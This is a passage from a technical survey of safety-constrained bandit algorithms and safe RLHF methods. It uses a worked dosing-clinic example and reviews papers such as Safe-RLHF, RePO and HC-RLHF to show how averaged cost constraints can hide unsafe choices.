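To apply it to the clinic, let g(x) = x, keep the slope of 0.5, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 0.2 at the full dose, and so 0.2x at dose x. With p = 0.01, the square root is 3.03, and the largest permitted dose is

0.3 / (0.5 + 0.2 × 3.03) = 0.27,

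compared with 0.6 under the expected-cost constraint. If the clinic knew that the noise was normal, it could replace 3.03 with 2.33, the 99% point of the normal distribution, and give a dose of 0.31.

| Tail probability p | Largest dose, any sub-Gaussian noise | Largest dose, normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 0.001 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 0.00001 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

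Replacing the expected-cost limit with a 5% limit on the tail probability p halves the largest allowed dose, to 0.30. Reducing p by a further factor of 5,000 lowers the dose only to 0.21, because sub-Gaussian tails fall off so fast. If the clinic knew only the standard deviation, it would have to use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a given variance, and the largest dose for p = 0.01 would be 0.12.

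For identical patients, the new constraint is the same as an expected-cost limit of 0.136, because a dose of 0.27 has that expected cost. When patients differ, no single tighter limit on expected cost can replace the constraint. Under a limit of 0.136, a tolerant patient with a slope of 0.2 could receive a dose of 0.68, and with normal noise the toxicity would have an 11% chance of exceeding 0.3. Lemma 1 limits this patient to a dose of 0.37.

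### How the algorithm learns the dose

The algorithm, High Probability Constrained UCB, first removes the effect of the dose from the data. It divides each cost by g(x_t), which leaves ⟨z_t, μ*⟩ + ξ_t, an ordinary linear observation whose noise no longer depends on the dose. It then builds the usual confidence set for μ* and proceeds as follows for each new patient:

1. Find the highest value of ⟨z_t, μ⟩ over the confidence set.
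2. Add the margin R√(2 log(1/p)) and divide τ by the sum. The result is the largest permitted value of g(x_t), up to a maximum of 1. (If the sum is negative, every dose is permitted.)
3. Give the largest permitted dose if the optimistic estimate of the reward is positive, and no dose otherwise.

In the original clinic, the noise was the same at every dose, so one patient at 0.6 gave as much information as nine at 0.2. Here the noise shrinks along with the signal, so after dividing by the dose, every dose above zero is equally informative. The learner can therefore locate the limit without going near it. If the slope is known to be at most 1, the clinic starts at a dose of 0.19. After 100 patients with typical readings (and δ = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, as before), it can give 0.25, close to the final 0.27.

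Dragazis and Pacchiano note that the algorithm needs no prior knowledge of a safe action. But in the model, a dose of zero is always safe because it has no cost and no noise. In the original clinic, where the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 at every dose, Lemma 1's margin alone would be 0.303 for p = 0.01. That is just above the threshold, so the clinic could not certify any dose. The model does not cover patients whose toxicity score can be high without treatment.

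The regret is of order (1 + LS/τ) d√T, up to logarithmic factors, where L now bounds the size of the contexts. The tail probability p does not appear in the bound because regret compares the learner with the best dose under the same realized-cost constraint. A clinic that gives everyone a dose of 0.27 therefore has essentially no regret, although each patient receives 0.33 less expected benefit than at a dose of 0.6. Whether the added safety justifies that loss depends on how harmful a toxicity above 0.3 is, which the algorithm has no information about.

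### What the experiments measured

Dragazis and Pacchiano compared their algorithm with a baseline, based on the work of Pacchiano and colleagues, that limits only the expected cost. They counted how often the realized cost violated its constraint at each of ten thresholds from 0.1 to 1.

| Threshold τ | Realized-cost algorithm | Expected-cost baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 23.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 20.2% |
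| 1.0 | 0.02% | 13.2% |

The baseline's guarantee does not cover realized costs, so these results do not violate it, and Dragazis and Pacchiano acknowledge that a direct comparison is not entirely appropriate. The figures still show how much an expected-cost guarantee can leave uncontrolled. But the table omits how much reward the cautious algorithm gave up to achieve its 0.02%.

The paper does not say clearly which data the table uses. If they come from its simulations, the baseline's rates are below one half because the contexts point in random directions. The expected reward is negative for about half of them, and for those the best dose is zero, which never exceeds the threshold. The contexts and cost weights also have length 1 in these simulations, so no expected cost can exceed 1. At τ = 1 the baseline's constraint would therefore rule out nothing, and noise alone would account for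 the 13.2%.

The second set of experiments used NASA measurements of lithium-ion batteries. The electric current was the dose, the change in voltage was the reward and the temperature was the cost. A language model turned the records of the previous five time steps into a context of 2,048 numbers. Dragazis and Pacchiano fitted a linear model to about half of the data, then treated the fitted weights as the truth when running the algorithm on the rest. This guarantees that the linear assumption holds, so the experiment cannot show what happens when real temperatures depart from it. Here too, they reported regret curves rather than counts of overheating.

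### What the guarantee still requires

The designer must know the curve g. Dragazis and Pacchiano suggest estimating it from earlier studies as a population average. A patient's curve may differ from the average, and the algorithm cannot detect this because it divides every cost by the same g.

The designer must also supply the noise scale R, and an error in R now does more damage than under an expected-cost constraint, where R affects only the confidence set and its influence fades as data accumulate. Here R also determines a permanent margin. If the true standard deviation at the full dose is 0.4 instead of 0.2, a dose of 0.27 exceeds the threshold for 6.5% of patients instead of the permitted 1%, even if the clinic knows the slope exactly. According to the paper, a valid upper bound on R can replace the true value, but this lowers the dose.

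In the model, R is the same for every patient and only the dose changes the noise. The model doesn't cover the two treatments with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.5, because its action is a single number and can't represent a choice between drugs. Dragazis and Pacchiano leave more general kinds of heteroscedastic noise for future work.

Finally, p applies to each round separately. Lemma 1 is therefore weaker than one claim in the introduction, that the realized cost stays below the threshold at every round. If each of 100 patients independently had a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, the chance of at least one such patient would be 63%. A clinic that wanted at most a 1% chance over 1,000 patients could set p to 0.00001, which corresponds to a dose of 0.21 in the table above. That dose meets the clinic's target only if the noise really is sub-Gaussian that far out in the tail.

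### Quantiles, variance and the worst cases

Limiting the probability that the cost exceeds τ is the same as limiting a quantile of the cost; for example, p = 0.05 requires the 95% quantile to be at most τ. A quantile does not depend on how bad the outcomes beyond it are. The main alternative is to limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over a stated worst fraction of outcomes.

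For normal noise the choice matters little. The 95% quantile is the mean plus 1.64 standard deviations, and the CVaR over the worst 5% is the mean plus 2.06. The clinic with normal noise could give a dose of 0.31 under a 99% quantile limit and 0.29 under a limit on the worst 1%. The measures disagree when the noise has another shape, as with these three treatments:

- Treatment A produces a toxicity of 0 or 0.28, with equal probability.
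- Treatment B produces 0.2 for 96% of patients and 0.5 for the other 4%.
- Treatment C produces 0.2 for 96% of patients and 2.5 for the other 4%.

| | Expected cost | Variance | 95% quantile | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.14 | 0.020 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.21 | 0.003 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.29 | 0.203 | 0.2 | 2.04 |

All three treatments pass a limit of 0.3 on both the expected cost and the 95% quantile. The quantile is identical for B and C, although the rare reaction is five times as severe under C. Variance does identify C as risky, but it counts unusually good outcomes the same way as bad ones, so it makes A look worse than B even though no patient on A ever exceeds the threshold.

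A limit of 0.3 on the CVaR permits only A. CVaR is never lower than the mean or the matching quantile, so a limit on CVaR also applies to both of them. But most of the data provide little information about CVaR. Out of 1,000 patients, only 50 belong to the worst 5% and only 10 to the worst 1%. If a severe reaction is so rare that it has not yet occurred, neither the CVaR nor the average computed from the data will reflect it.

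When the actions are unrelated, a learner must also try risky ones to find out which satisfy a CVaR limit. In *Constrained regret minimization for multi-criterion multi-armed bandits* (2020), the learner looks for the action with the lowest expected loss among those whose CVaR is below a bound. Over T rounds, it plays each of the other actions, including those that are too risky, at most on the order of log T times on average. This limits how often it plays a dangerous action over the whole run, whereas a stage-wise constraint would have excluded that action from the start. The algorithm also reports whether any action satisfies the bound, and is correct with high probability.

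Readers have to check which tail a paper's CVaR refers to. *Risk-Constrained Thompson Sampling for CVaR Bandits* (2020) points out that an earlier algorithm, CVaR-UCB, looks for the action with the highest CVaR because a high CVaR there corresponds to a high reward. In other papers, it corresponds to a large loss.

### Trading reward against variance

Some risk-averse methods have no limit at all. Makarova, Usmanova and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-averse Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization*, give each action the score

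f(x) − αρ²(x),

where f is the expected reward, ρ² is the variance of the noise and α ≥ 0 states how much the user dislikes variance. A high enough reward can make up for any variance. With α = 1, an action with an expected reward of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 0.55 and beats a steady action with a reward of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, which scores 0.49. With α = 2, the scores are 0.30 and 0.48, and the steady action wins. Nothing in the method tells a clinic which α keeps the share of badly affected patients below 1%.

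The learner does not know the variance in advance, so the algorithm, RAHBO, repeats each chosen action k times and computes the average and sample variance of the results. It fits one Gaussian process to the averages and another to the variances, then picks the action with the highest optimistic score, which assumes a high reward and a low variance. The learner will therefore try actions that may turn out to be very noisy. With ten repetitions and normal noise, a single variance estimate typically has an error of about 47% of the true variance. The theory also requires bounds on the RKHS norms of the reward and variance functions, and the experiments used the customary constant confidence width of 2 rather than the theoretical width.

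In one test by Makarova and colleagues, a function had three equally high maxima with different amounts of noise. A standard optimistic algorithm chose the noisiest maximum most often, because it takes more trials to reduce the uncertainty about a noisy action, and the algorithm's optimistic estimate of its reward stays high for longer. The risk-averse algorithm RAHBO mostly chose the maximum with the least noise. In a simulation based on measurements from the Swiss X-ray free-electron laser, RAHBO found settings with much less variation in the pulse energy and only a slightly lower average.

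An engineer can cheaply test a laser setting ten times, but repeating a treatment in a clinic requires another patient each time. *Efficient Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization for Risk-Aware AutoRL* (2026) addresses the expense of repetition by adapting the number of repeats to the estimated uncertainty. It applies this method to tuning reinforcement learning systems, where each evaluation is an expensive training run.

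### When the cost only records whether harm occurred

Defenders of the expected-cost constraint can reasonably reply that the designer can handle the whole tail problem through the definition of the cost. If the cost is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, the expected cost equals the probability of harm, q, so the constraint already limits that probability. The variance adds no information, because it is always q(1 − q).

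The clinic could do this by recording a 1 whenever a patient's toxicity score exceeds 0.3 and requiring an expected value of at most 0.01. It would no longer have to assume a noise scale to convert an average into a tail probability. But it would need a new cost model, because a straight line through the origin is a bad fit for the probability of a score above 0.3. With the dose-scaled normal noise, that probability is 0.6% at a dose of 0.3, 11% at 0.4 and 50% at 0.6.

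The clinic would also learn more slowly. Scores of 0.29 and 0.05 both become 0, so the record no longer shows which patients came close to the threshold. Using only these records at a single dose, the clinic would need about 300 patients, all recorded as 0, to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1%. The method of Dragazis and Pacchiano gets close to its final dose with 100 patients because it assumes a shape for the tail without testing it.

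### Dose-finding trials

Early-stage cancer trials use binary costs. *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Trials* (Aziz, Kaufmann and Riviere, 2019) describes trials with 3 to 10 dose levels, in which the outcome is 1 if the patient has a harmful side effect. Doctors set a target probability of toxicity, typically between 0.2 and 0.35. They accept rates that would be unacceptable for a headache pill because the patients have a life-threatening disease, and a dose that is too low leaves them without an effective treatment.

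The aim of these trials is to find the maximum tolerated dose, which Aziz and colleagues define as the dose whose toxicity is closest to the target. Despite the name, its toxicity can exceed the target. For example, if the target is 0.3 and two doses have toxicities of 0.2 and 0.35, the maximum tolerated dose is the second, which an expected-cost constraint with τ = 0.3 would forbid.

Doctors often still use a rule called the 3+3 design. Three patients receive the lowest dose. If none of them has a toxic reaction, the next three receive the next higher dose. If exactly one does, three more patients receive the same dose, and the dose is raised only if none of those three reacts. In all other cases, doctors stop the trial and recommend the previous dose. At a dose that harms 45% of patients, this rule still has a 23% chance of raising the dose. Aziz and colleagues describe its guarantees as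 very weak.

An alternative proposal, Thompson sampling, picks each dose with the probability that it is the maximum tolerated dose given the data so far. To control overdosing, one variant never skips an untested dose and also excludes doses that are likely to be too toxic. Its exclusion rule is far more permissive than a certified set, because it removes a dose only if the probability that the dose is more toxic than the maximum tolerated dose is above 0.8.

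*Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents SEEDA, an algorithm that maximizes the number of patients who benefit while limiting the average toxicity over all patients. SEEDA gives every dose once at the start, then chooses from an admissible set. This set contains doses that might be safe, because its formula adds the uncertainty to the parameter in the direction that lowers the estimated toxicity. The paper describes these doses as satisfying the limit with high confidence, but its proofs fit the first description, since they show that the set rarely omits a safe dose and excludes the unsafe ones only after enough patients have been treated.

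In one of their simulated trials there are six doses, the limit is 0.35, and 300 groups of three patients take part.

| Toxicity of the dose | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of benefit | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Patients, SEEDA | 11% | 9% | 31% | 32% | 12% | 5% |
| Patients, continual reassessment method | 0.1% | 0.4% | 3% | 34% | 58% | 5% |

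SEEDA gave 17% of patients a dose above the toxicity limit, although the average toxicity over all patients was only about 20%. The continual reassessment method, an established design that gives the dose whose estimated toxicity is closest to the target, gave such doses to 63% of patients. It was mostly working as designed, because a dose with 45% toxicity is closer to the 35% target than a dose with 20% toxicity.

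SEEDA's first step can do harm that being cautious later cannot undo. In a simulation with efficacy curves fitted to a real data set, two of the doses had toxicities of 0.6 and 0.8. SEEDA gave each of them once in 300 allocations (0.33%). It avoided both doses after the initial trial, but the patients in that trial had already received them.

The six-dose trial also shows how any upper limit can allow unnecessary harm. The third and fourth doses are equally effective, and both are well within the limit, but the fourth harms an extra 5% of patients. SEEDA recommended each in about 47% of the trials, because it doesn't distinguish between costs below the limit. A second version, SEEDA-Plateau, assumes that the benefit stops growing above some dose and looks for the lowest dose that gives the full benefit. It recommended the third dose in 87% of the trials. To avoid such harm more generally,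 an algorithm could choose the lowest-cost action among those with nearly the highest reward.

### What a count of harms leaves out

Capping the expected value of a binary cost limits how often harm occurs but does not distinguish between kinds of harm. In the trials of Shen and colleagues, the cost is 1 if a patient has a dose-limiting toxicity, a side effect serious enough to restrict the dose, within a fixed period after treatment. Suppose two drugs each cause such a toxicity in 20% of patients. All the patients affected by the first drug recover within a week, but one in ten of those affected by the second dies. The two drugs have the same expected cost, although the second kills 2% of all patients who take it. Their CVaR at the 5% level is also the same, because the worst 5% of outcomes have a cost of 1 under both drugs.

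The designer could give severe reactions a higher cost, say 10 for a death and 1 for any other dose-limiting toxicity. This brings back the problem that the binary cost had solved, because different cost distributions can again have the same mean. A drug that causes a non-fatal reaction in 30% of patients and a drug that kills 3% and harms nobody else both have an expected cost of 0.3. The weights set how many non-fatal reactions count as much as one death, and a constraint on expected cost lets the learner exchange them at that rate.

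Setting a separate limit for each kind of harm avoids trading one against another. A trial could allow dose-limiting toxicities in at most 30% of patients and deaths in at most 1%, and several of the algorithms for linear costs accept more than one constraint. But rarer harms take more data to rule out. If 5 of 30 patients have toxic reactions and none die, the trial gives useful evidence about the first limit but almost none about the second. Aziz and colleagues note that these trials often have very few patients, so doctors would have to justify the limit on deaths mainly with other evidence, such as animal studies and experience with related drugs.

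## When does averaging over actions, rounds or prompts hide unsafe choices?

Most of the harms in the last section occurred because noise pushed the actual cost above the limit, even though the expected cost met it. Some algorithms also let the chosen action's expected cost exceed the limit, because they cap only an average over the actions a policy might take, the rounds of a run, or the prompts a language model receives. A low cost for one action, round or prompt can then offset a high cost for another.

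### A lottery over treatments

In 2020, Pacchiano and colleagues introduced OPLB (optimistic-pessimistic linear bandit), which chooses a policy in each round and then draws an action from it. When costs are linear, a policy's expected cost depends only on its average action, so OPLB can compute a pessimistic cost for each policy with the same formula LC-LUCB uses for each action. It keeps the policies whose pessimistic cost is at most τ and picks the one with the highest optimistic reward.

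OPB is a simpler version for K unrelated actions. For each action a, it computes upper bounds u_a^r on the expected reward and u_a^c on the expected cost. It then chooses the probabilities π_a that maximize

Σ_a π_a u_a^r subject to Σ_a π_a u_a^c ≤ τ.

Two actions are enough, as an earlier section noted. If action 1 is below the limit and action 2 above it, the probability of action 2 is

(τ − u_1^c) / (u_2^c − u_1^c).

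Suppose the two actions have expected costs of 0 and 1, the second earns more reward, and τ = 0.1. Once the learner knows the costs, the formula gives the second action a probability of 0.1. In 10,000 rounds, the learner plays it about 1,000 times, and each time the expected cost is ten times the limit. More data will not make these plays rarer, because the best permitted policy also plays the second action 10% of the time.

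Pacchiano and colleagues accept that averaging over actions can hide unsafe choices, because it allows a higher reward. Limiting only the average cost also lets the learner try unrelated actions, which a limit on each action rules out.

The clinic's two unrelated drugs illustrate both points. The old drug had a benefit of 0.5 and a toxicity of 0.1, and the new drug had a benefit of 0.8 and a toxicity of either 0.2 or 0.4. If the limit applies to the policy's expected cost, the clinic can give the new drug to a random 22% of patients from the start. Even if the new drug had the highest possible toxicity of 1, the policy's expected cost would be 0.78 × 0.1 + 0.22 × 1, just under the limit of 0.3. Random assignment replaces the partial dose that let the linear algorithms explore, and the 22% is the same as before. The proof for LC-LUCB therefore carries over, with a mixture of policies in place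 of a mixture of actions.

If the new drug's toxicity is 0.2, the clinic will eventually give it to nearly everyone. If it is 0.4, the best policy raises the average benefit from 0.5 to 0.7 by giving the drug to two thirds of patients, even though the clinic knows that the drug's toxicity is above its limit.

OPB's regret is of order (1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀))√(KT), up to logarithmic factors. OPLB's bound, applied to the K actions as a linear problem, would have K√T in place of √(KT). OPB is easy to compute because the learner can compare all single actions and pairs of actions. But OPLB can be intractable even on the star-convex sets where LC-LUCB is tractable, so averaging does not always simplify the computation.

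Pacchiano and colleagues also extend the method to nonlinear costs, where a limit on each action's cost could permanently prevent the algorithm from choosing some safe actions. Their regret bound depends on the eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each can still reveal something the earlier ones did not. They do not show how to compute the policy efficiently.

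In one experiment, OPB chose among four actions with rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 and costs of 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2. The experiment used cost thresholds of 0.8 and 0.2. The fourth action had the highest reward and met both thresholds, so the best policy was to choose it every time rather than randomize. The second and third actions exceeded the lower threshold, but the plots show only average cost, not how often the learner tried those actions.

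### When a lottery is acceptable

If the cost is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, choosing between drugs at random need not increase anyone's risk. Suppose one drug always causes harm and another never does. A patient who has a 10% chance of receiving the first, and otherwise receives the second, faces the same risk as a patient who takes a drug that harms one person in ten. The expected number of harmed patients is also the same.

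A company that cares only about how many customers opt out of its notifications could reasonably accept such a policy. But with the lottery, unlike the single drug, the clinic knows after the draw which patients the drug will harm and can still withhold it. A policy-level constraint permits the treatment anyway, because it applies only to the probabilities before the draw.

If the cost is a severity score, the two cases also differ in who bears the harm. A toxicity of 1 in a tenth of patients has the same average as a toxicity of 0.1 in all of them, but it may put people in hospital, while the milder toxicity may go unnoticed. Pacchiano and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that a constraint on the average is not sufficient for safety in some problems, and they present the version with a limit on each action for those.

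### Rounds that cancel out

A learner can also exceed the limit in some rounds and make up for it in others. Suppose τ = 0.5 and the expected cost alternates between 1 and 0. Half of the rounds exceed the limit by 0.5 and half fall short by 0.5. Over T rounds,

- the net violation, Σ_t (c_t − τ), is zero;
- the sum of the excesses, Σ_t max(0, c_t − τ), is 0.5 × T/2 = 0.25T.

After 10,000 rounds the first measure is still 0 and the second is 2,500. A theorem that bounds only the net violation therefore allows a learner to break the limit in half of all rounds forever.

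Some common algorithms do behave like this. A Lagrangian method puts a price λ on cost, chooses the action with the highest r − λc, and then updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(c_t − τ)),

where η is a step size. The price rises after an expensive round and falls after a cheap one. If it starts at zero, adding up the updates shows that the net violation is at most λ/η, so a proof that the price stays bounded also bounds the net violation. The sum of the excesses has no such link to the price.

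Suppose the clinic knows that the new drug's toxicity is 0.4 and uses this method with η = 0.1. The new drug scores 0.8 − 0.4λ and the old one scores 0.5 − 0.1λ, so the new drug scores higher as long as λ is below 1. λ starts at zero and rises by 0.01 with each patient, so the first 100 patients all receive the new drug. After that, the clinic repeats a cycle of one patient on the old drug and two on the new one. This cycle gives the new drug to two-thirds of patients, the same share as the lottery, without choosing any drug at random.

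The algorithm can instead raise the penalty weight by η max(0, c_t − τ), so that the weight never falls. Under this rule, the clinic gives the new drug to the first 100 patients and the old drug to everyone else.

| After 10,000 patients | Price rises and falls | Price only rises |
|---|---|---|
| Patients on the new drug | 6,700 | 100 |
| Net violation | 10 | −1,970 |
| Sum of the excesses | 670 | 10 |
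| Average benefit | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Later work, such as that of Bollini and colleagues, often counts only the excess over the cap, because staying below the cap for one patient does nothing for another who received too much. Penalizing the excess also removes the incentive to offset high-cost rounds with low-cost ones. The last row of the table shows the resulting loss in benefit.

Letting low-cost rounds offset high-cost ones is still appropriate when the cost uses up a shared resource, such as the charge in a satellite's battery. Whether to do so therefore depends on whether a low cost in one round really repairs or makes up for a high cost in another.

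### Language model training as a bandit problem

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train language models to give helpful replies. People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training adjusts the language model so that its replies score well under the reward model.

If a language model gives each prompt a single reply, choosing replies is a contextual bandit problem. The prompt is the context, the reply is the action, and the model is the policy, since it draws each reply at random. The next prompt does not depend on the reply. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, note that RLHF for language models traditionally uses this single-step form.

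Researchers also describe the same training as a sequence of decisions, one for each token (a word or part of a word). The two descriptions are compatible because the reward and cost models score the reply only once it is complete. A conversation with several turns doesn't fit the bandit model, because each reply influences what the user writes next.

Users normally do not see the replies that the model produces during training, so an unsafe reply at that stage does little direct harm, unlike an unsafe choice at the clinic. The constraint matters mainly because it shapes the finished model.

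Safe-RLHF, the method whose cost model Pandit and colleagues criticized, gives unsafe replies a positive cost C(x, y), where x is the prompt and y the reply. It maximizes the average reward subject to

E_{x∼D, y∼π(·|x)}[ C(x, y) ] ≤ 0,

where D is the distribution of prompts. There is also a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This constraint averages twice, over the replies to each prompt and over the prompts. The constraint for OPLB averages only over the actions available in one round, so it would have to hold for each prompt separately.

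### How safe replies compensate for unsafe ones

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the resulting problem "safety compensation". In their example, the model's replies to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies the constraint, but the second reply is unsafe. Its cost could rise to 10 without violating the constraint.

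The scale of the scores makes this worse. In the cost model that Peng and colleagues describe, the probability that people label a reply unsafe is σ(C), with the same σ as in the Bradley–Terry model. For the two replies, this probability is about 0.00005 and 0.993, so the average probability is almost one half, although the average score looks comfortably safe. Lowering the first score from −10 to −20 would hardly change how people judge that reply, but it would let the second score rise to 20. A limit on the average probability would prevent this, because no reply can have a probability below zero.

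To test whether compensation affects training, Peng and colleagues chose sets of prompts on which the language model Alpaca-7B started from different average costs. On one set, the average was already below the threshold, but the cost model rated nearly half of the replies unsafe. Training with the Safe-RLHF constraint did not improve safety on this set, which makes sense because a constraint that is already satisfied does little to reduce costs further. Near the end of these experiments, about a third of the replies in each batch of 128 were still unsafe with Safe-RLHF, compared with only a few under the paper's proposed method. Because Peng and colleagues chose the prompts deliberately, the experiment shows that compensation can happen but not how common it is.

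### A penalty for the excess alone

The proposed method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), aims for C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every reply. It replaces the average cost with the average excess,

E[ max(0, C(x, y)) ].

The excess is never negative, so its average is zero only if the probability of an unsafe reply is zero. For the costs −10 and 5, the average excess is 2.5, and making the first reply safer would not lower it.

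Peng and colleagues prove that the strict problem is equivalent to choosing the policy π that minimizes

max over λ ≥ 0 of { −E[R(x, y)] + β KL(π‖π_ref) + λ E[max(0, C(x, y))] },

where R is the reward and the KL term penalizes distance from the original model π_ref. If the average excess is positive, a large enough λ makes the expression arbitrarily large, so the minimum can only be at a policy with no excess.

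In practice, RePO divides each batch of replies into safe and unsafe ones. It only tries to increase the reward on the safe replies, but on the unsafe ones it trades reward against cost at the current penalty λ. This penalty, which corresponds to the rising price in the clinic example, increases with the average excess and never falls.

The equivalence does not make the trained model strictly safe. In the proof, λ can grow without limit, but the experiments cap it at 15 for one model and 80 for the other, so a high enough reward can outweigh the penalty for an unsafe reply. Unless sampling is restricted, a language model also gives every possible reply a nonzero probability, including unsafe ones. Peng and colleagues describe finding a strictly safe model as extremely hard and perhaps impossible.

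The table compares RePO with Safe-RLHF and SACPO, which both limit average cost. The cost model that guided the training also scored the replies in the first two columns of results. GPT-4o judged the replies in the last column, most of them to different prompts written to test for harmful behaviour.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe replies, cost model | Safe replies, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
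| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| | Safe-RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Instruction tuning only | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe-RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

On Llama3.2-3B, Safe-RLHF kept the average cost well below its limit of zero, yet the cost model classified 23% of the replies as unsafe. RePO reduced this to 8.5%. Its average helpfulness score was also slightly higher than the starting model's, while Safe-RLHF's was lower. However, GPT-4o still classified more than a quarter of RePO's replies as unsafe on both models.

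Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe-RLHF as a test of the rectified penalty alone, but the models also differed in how they were trained. For Alpaca-7B, the Safe-RLHF version was a public model that another group had trained. For Llama3.2-3B, Peng and colleagues trained both versions but used a learning rate 2.5 times as high for RePO. The results are good evidence for the whole method, and the training curves support the explanation, but the table does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

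### More confidence in the same average

The 2025 paper by Chittepu and colleagues addresses a different weakness of Safe-RLHF. Training only tries to satisfy the average-cost constraint and gives no guarantee that the finished model does. Their method, High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), adds a test:

1. Divide the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. Train a candidate model with a stricter constraint, which adds a margin for uncertainty to the average cost.
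3. Generate replies to the m test prompts and compute an upper confidence bound on the average cost, C̄ + t·s/√m, where C̄ and s are the sample mean and standard deviation and t is a quantile of Student's t distribution.
4. Release the candidate if the bound is at most zero. Otherwise, report "No Solution Found".

In the last case, the developer might go back to the original model. The margin in step 2 makes the candidate more likely to pass. The method belongs to the Seldonian framework, a family of algorithms that must satisfy a chosen constraint with probability at least 1 − δ.

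Chittepu and colleagues applied it to three language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They report that it produced safe models with high probability and could improve both helpfulness and harmlessness over earlier methods. A model counts as safe here if its average cost is within the limit.

The test therefore does not detect when low costs on some prompts offset high costs on others. Suppose a model's replies have a cost of −10 on half of the prompts and 5 on the other half. The average is −2.5 and the standard deviation is 7.5. With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 test prompts, the upper bound is about −2.1, so the model passes. It would typically pass with only 30 prompts. More test data would only make the developer more certain of the average, which hides the unsafe replies to half of the prompts.

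The 1 − δ guarantee also counts "No Solution Found" as a safe result. With δ = 0.05, a training procedure that always produced models slightly above the limit would pass the test in up to 5% of runs, and every model it released would violate the constraint. The guarantee limits how often the procedure releases such a model, but it doesn't give the probability that a released model is safe.

The t-based bound is exact only if the sample mean is normally distributed, which can be a bad approximation when a few replies have very high costs. Chittepu and colleagues also offer a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which avoids the normal approximation but requires bounded costs.

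The second assumption is that a cost of zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe replies. HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons, without the safe and unsafe labels that Safe-RLHF uses. Adding 3 to the cost of every reply to a prompt would leave all comparisons between those replies unchanged. The comparisons alone therefore do not determine which scores are safe, and a limit of zero needs some other justification.

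### Comparing the whole distribution of costs

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares cost distributions instead of average costs. Its method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), is based on first-order stochastic dominance. A new model's costs are stochastically smaller than a reference model's if, for every level c, the new model is no more likely to produce a cost above c. Equivalently, each quantile of the new model's costs is no higher than the same quantile of the reference model's.

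This condition would prevent a model from making its most harmful replies worse and compensating by making its safest replies even safer. The condition would also lower every risk measure that is a weighted average of the cost quantiles, including CVaR.

The training objective is weaker than the condition. Write Q_ref(q) and Q_new(q) for the cost quantiles of the two models. RAD requires

∫₀¹ max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q)) dq ≥ κ,

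where the designer chooses κ. The integral adds up the improvements and ignores every quantile that became worse. For example, suppose the reference model's costs are −2 for half of its replies and 5 for the other half, and the new model's are −10 and 6. The integral is 0.5 × 8 = 4, so the new model satisfies the constraint with κ = 4 even though its unsafe replies have become worse. They could cost 100 without changing the integral, while a limit on the average would reject such a model.

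Chittepu and colleagues state that the integral alone does not certify dominance. They also let a designer give the upper quantiles more weight. With all the weight on the upper half, the integral in the example would be zero.

In experiments, RAD produced less harmful responses than Safe-RLHF and the starting model, and its helpfulness was competitive with Safe-RLHF's. It also did better on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that differ from the training prompts. These results suggest that the objective works better in practice than its constraint, as written, guarantees.

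Even full dominance would not keep the cost of an individual prompt from rising, because it compares costs pooled across all prompts. Suppose the reference model's costs are −10 on prompt A and 5 on prompt B, and the new model's are 4 on A and −11 on B. Sorted from lowest to highest, the new model's costs are −11 and 4, compared with −10 and 5 for the reference model, so the new model dominates. But a user who sends prompt A used to get a safe reply and now gets an unsafe one. Dominance is also relative to the reference model, so dominance alone would allow the new model to be unsafe just as often.

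### The mix of prompts sets the limit

A constraint that averages cost over prompts can allow more harm per dangerous prompt when dangerous prompts are rarer. Suppose the limit is zero and replies to harmless prompts have an average cost of −10. If half of the prompts are dangerous, replies to them can have an average cost of up to 10. If only one prompt in ten is dangerous, that average can be as high as 90.

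The mix of prompts can also change after training. The model with costs of −10 and 5 has an average cost of −2.5 when the two kinds of prompt are equally common. If three quarters of users' prompts are the second kind, the average rises to 1.25 and the model violates its constraint, even though its replies haven't changed.

The same dependence affects a recent method that does not retrain the model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents LARA, which can generate several replies to a prompt and choose the one with the highest r − λc. It uses a small calibration set of prompts to set a single weight λ. If a constraint is needed, the best λ makes the expected cost exactly equal to the limit. In the paper's experiments, choosing among several complete replies performed best among the methods that leave the model unchanged,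 and came close to methods that retrain it.
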